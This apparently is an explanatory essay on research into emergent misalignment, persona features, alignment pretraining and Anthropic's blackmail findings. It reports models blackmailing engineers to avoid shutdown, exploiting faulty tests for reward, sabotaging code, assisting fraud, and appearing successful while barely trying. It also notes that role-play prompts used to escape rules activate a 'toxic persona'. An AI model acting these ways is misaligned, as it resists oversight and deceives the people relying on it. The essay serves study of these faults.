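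Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with more controls. They prepared 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any field made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not, so the fine-tuning itself was not the cause. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training changed in the same way, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing that training.

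To find out what had changed, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most, and strengthened each one in the original model to see whether it caused misalignment. Ten features had the strongest effect. They named the strongest the "toxic persona" because it was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misbehavior in the fine-tuned models.

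Suppose someone fine-tunes the garden shop's assistant on thousands of wrong answers about mowers. The model could learn each false fact separately, or it could become more likely to play a character who gives bad advice, a type that appears often in pretraining data. The second change makes all the wrong answers more probable at once, but that character also gives bad advice about medicine and money.

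Wang and colleagues then mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were wrong. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the answers were wrong, a level at which the tests still detected no misalignment. Training on just 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of the misalignment. A developer could therefore fix such a fault quickly, but might not know it was there.

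### How far this explains real incidents

Nobody has traced a public chatbot scandal to emergent misalignment. It is a poor explanation for Grok's posts in July 2025, because it comes from fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters, while those posts depended on instructions that xAI could remove. The persona features may be more relevant, because Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature also responds strongly to prompts that tell a model to adopt a character to escape its rules. A hostile thread and a few careless instructions might activate something similar, but no outsider has been able to examine Grok's activations.

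The commenter who thought Microsoft had tuned Bing Chat on sample dialogues also guessed that some came from Microsoft's earlier chatbots. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after a few steps of training on ordinary text written by people, which slightly supports the idea that such dialogues were a cause of Sydney's manner. But the effect was much weaker than that of training on deliberately wrong answers, and Microsoft never published its tuning data.

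Among the incidents, the GPT-4o update most closely matches the result in Betley et al. OpenAI rewarded replies that users liked, and the model went on to validate doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. But those are all ways of pleasing someone, so the behavior spread much less far than in Betley et al., where a model trained to write insecure code went on to endorse murder. Gemini's "please die" reply is a worse match. A model that misbehaved as often as the one in Betley et al. would have produced many such replies, and Google's tests would almost certainly have caught it.

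### Stories about misbehaving AI

Another commenter on Hubinger's post warned that Sydney could outlive Bing Chat, because later models could find articles and screenshots about Sydney through search or learn from them in training. Grok 4 has already picked up "MechaHitler" through search.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the training route by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, changing only the text about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including stories about evil machines. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

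The researchers then described situations to each model, such as designing its own successor, and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. They based some questions on articles and others on textbooks. The artificial documents covered only situations from the article questions, so the textbook questions show whether the effect spread to other situations.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
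|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Extra stories about misbehaving AI had little effect. The model trained on them chose between the two options at about the 50% rate expected from random guessing, and it did no worse than the baseline on the textbook questions. The filter had a larger effect, but it removed more than 9% of the pretraining text, and most of that text may not have been about evil machines. The strongest result is the improvement from stories about good AI, which held on the textbook questions too.

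All four models then had the same post-training. The one trained on text about well-behaved AI still did best, choosing the misaligned action 9% of the time under a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, against 34% for the baseline. The model trained on extra stories about bad AI also did better than the baseline, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct a behavior the model already recognizes. The paper reports that adding such stories late in training could cause a more lasting increase in misaligned behavior. These models are small, and choosing between two written options is very different from insulting a customer.

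Anthropic has made a larger claim about its own assistant, Claude. In fictional tests, Claude and models from other companies had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*. The claim made international news, including Leistner's (2026) *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*. The company found that training on documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced such behavior by more than a factor of three. That agrees with Tice and colleagues' main result, but it doesn't prove that stories about evil AI caused the blackmail.

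Training on good documents doesn't always help either. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by cheating, for example by exploiting a faulty test. The researchers trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as compatible with good character, hoping that learning to cheat would then not make the model worse in other ways. The documents did not prevent this effect, called emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues also failed to prevent it with stories about good AI.

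### From bad manners to hidden faults

Some safety researchers hoped that Bing Chat would serve as a warning shot, an alarming but mostly harmless failure that persuades people to act. One reply to Hubinger argued that warning shots can't work, because nothing terrible happens and anyone who wants to can call the failure a minor bug. Another answered that people already knew models could be misaligned, and that the real warning would come when a misaligned model was also capable of serious harm. The thread also quotes the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, who was sure people would see deliberate deception by AI "coming from far away".

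Public failures are easy to see because they are crude, but their absence can be weak evidence that a model is sound. Suppose half of all models have a serious hidden fault, and that 95% of sound models and 80% of faulty ones are polite in public. A rude model is then four times as likely to be faulty as sound, while a polite one has a 54% chance of being sound, only slightly above the initial 50%. Politeness would be stronger evidence if faulty models were usually rude, but companies tune all their models to be polite. Karnofsky expected Bing Chat to become less strange and warned that the improvement "might even provide false reassurance".

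Anthropic's work on blackmail directly tests this concern. It is also an example of a company finding a fault before release, unlike Sydney's behavior, which users discovered. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training, and the assessment found several problems, including blackmail in fictional dilemmas.

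Training the model on prompts like those in the test greatly reduced blackmail but did not improve its results on a separate assessment that Anthropic had kept out of training, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*. For example, according to a passage of the post that skybrian quotes on a link blog, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, yet in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Anthropic got better results by teaching the model the reasons for good behavior. The fault was found early but not fixed before launch, since the improvements Anthropic describes came in later versions of Claude.

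Laboratory dilemmas have the opposite weakness from public scandals, because researchers design them to bring out bad behavior. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the point of the blackmail exercise was to give policymakers something "visceral". The exercise shows what a model can do under pressure, but it is little evidence of how often that happens in use. Leading models also sabotaged code and assisted fraud in other tests, where they acted as autonomous agents, according to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026).

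Hubinger has since become more positive about today's models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he called most current models "pretty well aligned". Replying to a reader of that post, he agreed that the present level of safety work was succeeding but expected the alignment problem to get substantially harder.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that Anthropic's published assessments of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 would lead a reader to expect very well-aligned models, but that in practice they often seem misaligned. Its main complaint is that models try to appear successful and barely try on writing and conceptual tasks that are hard to check. This is one researcher's impression, not a measured rate. Users would also share few screenshots of this kind of fault, so it would rarely become a public incident.
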